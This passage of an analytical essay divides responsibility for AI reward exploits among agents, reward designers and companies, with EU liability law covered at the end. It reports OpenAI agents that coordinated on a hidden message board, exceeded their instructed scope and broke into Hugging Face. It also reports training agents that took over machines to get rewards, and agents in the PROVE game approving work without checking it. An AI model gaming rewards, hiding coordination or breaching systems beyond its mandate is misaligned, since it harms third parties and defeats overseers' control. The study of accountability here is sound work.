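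Some critics objected that the team was too small and its remit too narrow. Others argued that an investigation should not be called independent when the company under investigation can redact the report and decide who gets access next time. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They took no payment beyond the free credits, but they say they knew while editing that a harsh process might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. They stand by their conclusions and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except in the cases they mark. They also praise OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and inviting them back twice when the data proved incomplete. Without those visits, they could not have described the agents' roles in any detail.

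The limited date range seems to hinder assigning responsibility more than the redactions do. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues put the official start at 26 June, but they saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the package service, which erased the service's messages. Based on this period alone, the founder looks like the origin of the board.

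OpenAI's technical report also describes earlier events. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the same service asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff linked unusual activity to agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI adds that the research agents behind the July board had trained while the earlier board existed.

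The founder's transcript shows it working out for itself that it could leave messages. But an agent that had picked up the habit in training might produce the same transcript, because it would not remember where the habit came from. The founder could therefore have been an adopting agent whose source was active in May. To settle this, the investigators would have needed the training records, which they did not have.

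The chain also continued after 13 July. OpenAI reported that agents went on to compromise part of its research infrastructure by 19 July. Cotra, who had only OpenAI's report for this period, said that some of these agents had found the earlier messages and built on that work. If so, the founder and the coordinator also contributed to a break-in that happened after the coordinator and most of the agents it had directed had stopped running.

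## How much of the responsibility lies with whoever wrote the reward?

The calculations so far divide responsibility among the agents and take the reward as given. If the designers corrected the reward so that it always matched the intended objective, the gap would by definition be 0 in every episode. The coder could still add its configuration file, but the file would earn nothing. A flaw in the reward is therefore a but-for cause of every exploit.

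Every exploit depends on a flaw in the reward, so pointing to the flaw does little to explain any particular exploit. Every fire likewise needs oxygen, but fire investigators still look for the faulty heater. Fixing the whole reward would have prevented the exploit, but closing one loophole might not have. If the engineer had only stopped the testing tool from loading submitted configuration files, a determined coder might have ended the test run early instead, another trick that Hu and colleagues studied.

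### The flaw as another participant

We can add the flaw to the running example as a participant alongside the planner, coder and tester. Its reference policy is a strict check that never starts the testing tool. The gap of 1 now requires the flaw, the coder's file and the tester's approval, so each has a leave-one-out credit of 1. In the Shapley calculation, the gap appears when the last of these three joins. Each is the last of the three in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 and the planner gets 0. The coder and tester previously got 1/2 each because that calculation held the flaw fixed and divided the flaw's share between them.

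The 1/3 figure depends heavily on how one counts the participants, as the next table shows. Every participant listed could have prevented the exploit by acting alone.

| Participants | Share of each | Total for the human side |
|---|---|---|
| Coder, tester | 1/2 | 0 |
| Coder, tester, flaw | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Coder, tester, two people who could each have fixed the flaw | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Coder, three testers that all approved the file, flaw | 1/5 | 1/5 |

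A company could reduce its reward's share by adding careless testers, which is absurd if the share is supposed to measure blame.

The share given to a reward function is useful for repairs, since a leave-one-out credit of 1 shows that a better check would have been enough. It has no meaning as blame until someone assigns it to people, because a formula can't choose to be different. The share doesn't automatically pass to whoever wrote the reward. Under the conditions that Porter and colleagues set, that person must also have been able to choose otherwise and to foresee the consequences. Someone who relied on a common testing tool before anyone knew of the trick has an excuse that later users don't. The writer may also have designed a check that was sound for human programmers, which another company then used to train agents.

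If Porter and colleagues are right that AI agents can't be to blame, the coder's and tester's shares must also pass to people. When one company wrote the reward, trained the agents and built the team, it is responsible for the whole gap, however the shares are divided. The division matters for blame only when different people are responsible for different participants.

### Agents that learn what the score teaches

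The main argument for blaming the specification is that agents learn to do what they are rewarded for. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examines a game in which this happens without any training. Two agents each solve a task and then judge the other's work, over ten episodes that both remember. The rule allows an agent to accept the other's work only after reading its complete log. But a log is typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long, and the agents can send each other only about 1,000, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

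After each episode, both agents see a shared score, with 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was really correct. If the work is correct with probability p, a verdict earns on average

10p for accepting without the log, and 10(1 − p) for rejecting.

With p at 0.87, roughly its value in the experiments, accepting earns 8.7 and rejecting earns 1.3. The agents obey the rule at first, but they keep being told they were wrong and start writing themselves notes that relax it. With the model Qwen3.6-27B, both agents accepted without the log in 65.0% of episodes.

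An extra penalty for accepting bad work is a fragile remedy. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 and a wrong one costs 1, plus a further λ if the agent accepted bad work. Breaking the rule still pays whenever

λ < (4p − 2) / (1 − p).

The penalty must exceed about 11 when p is 0.87 and 36 when p is 0.95, so the incentive to approve work without looking at it grows as the agents become more competent.

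OpenAI found rewards with a similar effect in the training behind the Hugging Face attack. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It broke into where the library was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, which the interface didn't allow. It took full control of its machine, changed the time and also received a positive reward. OpenAI reports that both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during training runs that contributed to the main model.

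A second argument is that blaming agents can shield designers. A company can withdraw the "responsible" agent and keep the reward that will teach its replacement the same habit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the incident evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". That is true, but people chose the tasks, reduced the safeguards and designed the training that had rewarded similar behaviour. (OpenAI discusses these choices too.)

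These arguments show that designers share the responsibility, but agents given the same reward can still behave differently. Luo and colleagues trained the same model on fewer than 200 interactions, using a different reward. Without the log, this reward gave 0 for rejecting and −1 for accepting, whether or not the work was correct. They then put the trained agents back into the original game with the same prompts, memory and misleading score. Joint acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0%, with no detectable change in how many tasks the agents solved. When a trained agent played with an untrained one, it kept withholding approval while its partner kept accepting, even though both saw the same score. Different models also behaved differently when Hu and colleagues showed them the same exploit.

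How agents respond to their instructions is another reason to distinguish between them. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents in the Hugging Face incident were clearly told to use only one specified vulnerability and warned that other approaches would fail. Many recognised that the attack was out of scope and joined anyway, while at least one refused. An investigator who assigned all the responsibility to the specification would have to treat the agent that refused like those that joined.

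A defender of the agents can reply that people produced these differences too. Luo and colleagues created theirs by changing the training reward, so "the agent was at fault" may just mean that an earlier reward was at fault. And if training has often rewarded an agent for ignoring limits, an instruction to respect them is weak protection. This reply seems right about blame, but it is also a reason to analyze each agent's causal role separately, since a coding agent's habits may come from one company and a testing agent's from another.

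### What lay behind the Hugging Face attack

The flaw in OpenAI's scorer was probably not a but-for cause of the break-in. The scorer never checked how the agents had obtained their flags, which made an easy exploit possible, but the agents attacked Hugging Face largely to get past such a check. If OpenAI had corrected the scorer to match its instructions, the agents would have had at least as much reason to attack.

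The impossible tasks are a better candidate. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the intended vulnerability. An honest agent given one of these could only fail. OpenAI reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. This is lower than the estimate, perhaps because some agents had "solved" impossible tasks by other routes that the scorer accepted. These 198 tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

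This doesn't prove that removing the impossible tasks would have prevented the attack. Hard tasks also keep agents working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the board. The people who set those budgets therefore contributed too. So did the people who chose the agents' general instructions. In a later test, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the software and instructions of its public ChatGPT product.

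The agents' cooperation may also have come from training. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes this led some of them to improvise other channels when the tool was unavailable. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of the more serious kind, such as sharing data, rose sharply. An OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that training to collaborate might explain why agents accepted assignments from strangers on the board.

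Such training may also explain why agents ruined their own tasks to help others, since they could have learned to do this from a team reward. Suppose an agent gives up a 5% chance of passing and thereby raises the chances of ten others by 2 percentage points each. Its own expected score falls by 0.05, but the group's total rises by 0.15. If training had rewarded every agent for the group's total, it would have encouraged the sacrifice, and the habit could have persisted in an evaluation that scored them separately.

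However, OpenAI has not disclosed how it divided rewards in its multi-agent training, and the outside investigation did not cover training. The agents may have learned to follow instructions from other agents, in which case their sacrifices should depend on who gave the order. If they learned the habit from team rewards instead, their sacrifices should depend on how much the group stood to gain. The transcripts contain examples of both, since some agents gave in to recruiters and others ran risky experiments that no coordinator had yet assigned.

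### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson argued for judging each person by what they caused and whether they acted knowingly and freely. He rejected the common answers of blaming whoever is at the top or the group as a whole.

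The Hugging Face case fits this description well. One group wrote the benchmark's tasks, and different people at OpenAI trained the models, gave them a shared login and launched the evaluation. Knowledge was divided too. In late May, one internal team saw an agent use a message board and gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the security response in early July did not know about the board or did not grasp its significance, according to OpenAI, and the evaluations resumed.

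Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, writing about committees in 2011, used the term "responsibility void" for an outcome for which no individual member can be held morally responsible. Saying that an outcome has a responsibility void is a stronger claim than saying it has a problem of many hands, which means only that the responsible person is hard to find.

The running example has no causal void, since the flaw, the coder and the tester are all causes. But it could have a moral void. Suppose the reward's author doesn't know that agents will be able to submit configuration files, and the engineer who builds the team doesn't know that the testing tool loads them. Each is a but-for cause of the exploit, but neither can foresee it from what they know. If the agents can't be blameworthy either, then nobody is to blame for the exploit.

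This void disappears if either person could reasonably have asked the other. Researchers have published enough about rigged tests that a designer should now expect some exploit, even if they can't predict which. A true void therefore seems unlikely in the running example. Individuals at OpenAI are harder to judge because the published accounts don't show who knew what. Even if no employee was to blame, the company could be accountable for the result, because its staff collectively knew the warning signs.

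Companies can make voids less likely by assigning duties in advance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains a commitment in the EU's code for general-purpose AI that requires providers to allocate four responsibilities for serious risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must join the response to an incident and who may stop an evaluation. If one person had been assigned to combine the reports from May and July, that person would have been responsible for the failure to do so.

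### Who pays under the law

When agents have different owners, a court can decide which company pays without first deciding which agent was most responsible. The EU's Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) explains that an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Possible defendants include manufacturers, importers, companies that sell a product under their own brand, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside its manufacturer's control.

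The directive also covers the maker of a defective component. Suppose one company supplies the coder and another sells the whole team under its own brand. If a defect in the coder makes the product unsafe, an injured person could claim against both companies. Either might have to pay the full amount, and the two would then settle their shares. As with leave-one-out credit, each can be responsible for the whole, although the victim is compensated only once. The directive does not normally cover a company that merely uses the team, so a claim against it would usually depend on national negligence or contract law.

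Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) notes that courts may order defendants to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the defendants fail to do so. Missing evidence can therefore count against a company, whereas under the Blackstone rule uncertainty never increases an agent's blame. There is good reason for this difference, since the company usually controls the logs.

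Many reward exploits would fall outside the directive. Only natural persons can claim under it, and ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A business left with a useless program would have to rely on its contract. Hugging Face could not have used the directive either, because it is a company and the main model in the attack was never on sale.

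The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for national laws. In late October, Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Germany's work on its law was well advanced and Spain's was at an early stage. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland expected to meet the deadline but had not yet published a draft law. Italy has gone further with a separate decree, in force since 30 September, which gives anyone harmed by an AI system access to evidence and a rebuttable presumption of causation, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. The EU withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability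 rules*, reports that lawmakers are divided over whether to revive such rules.
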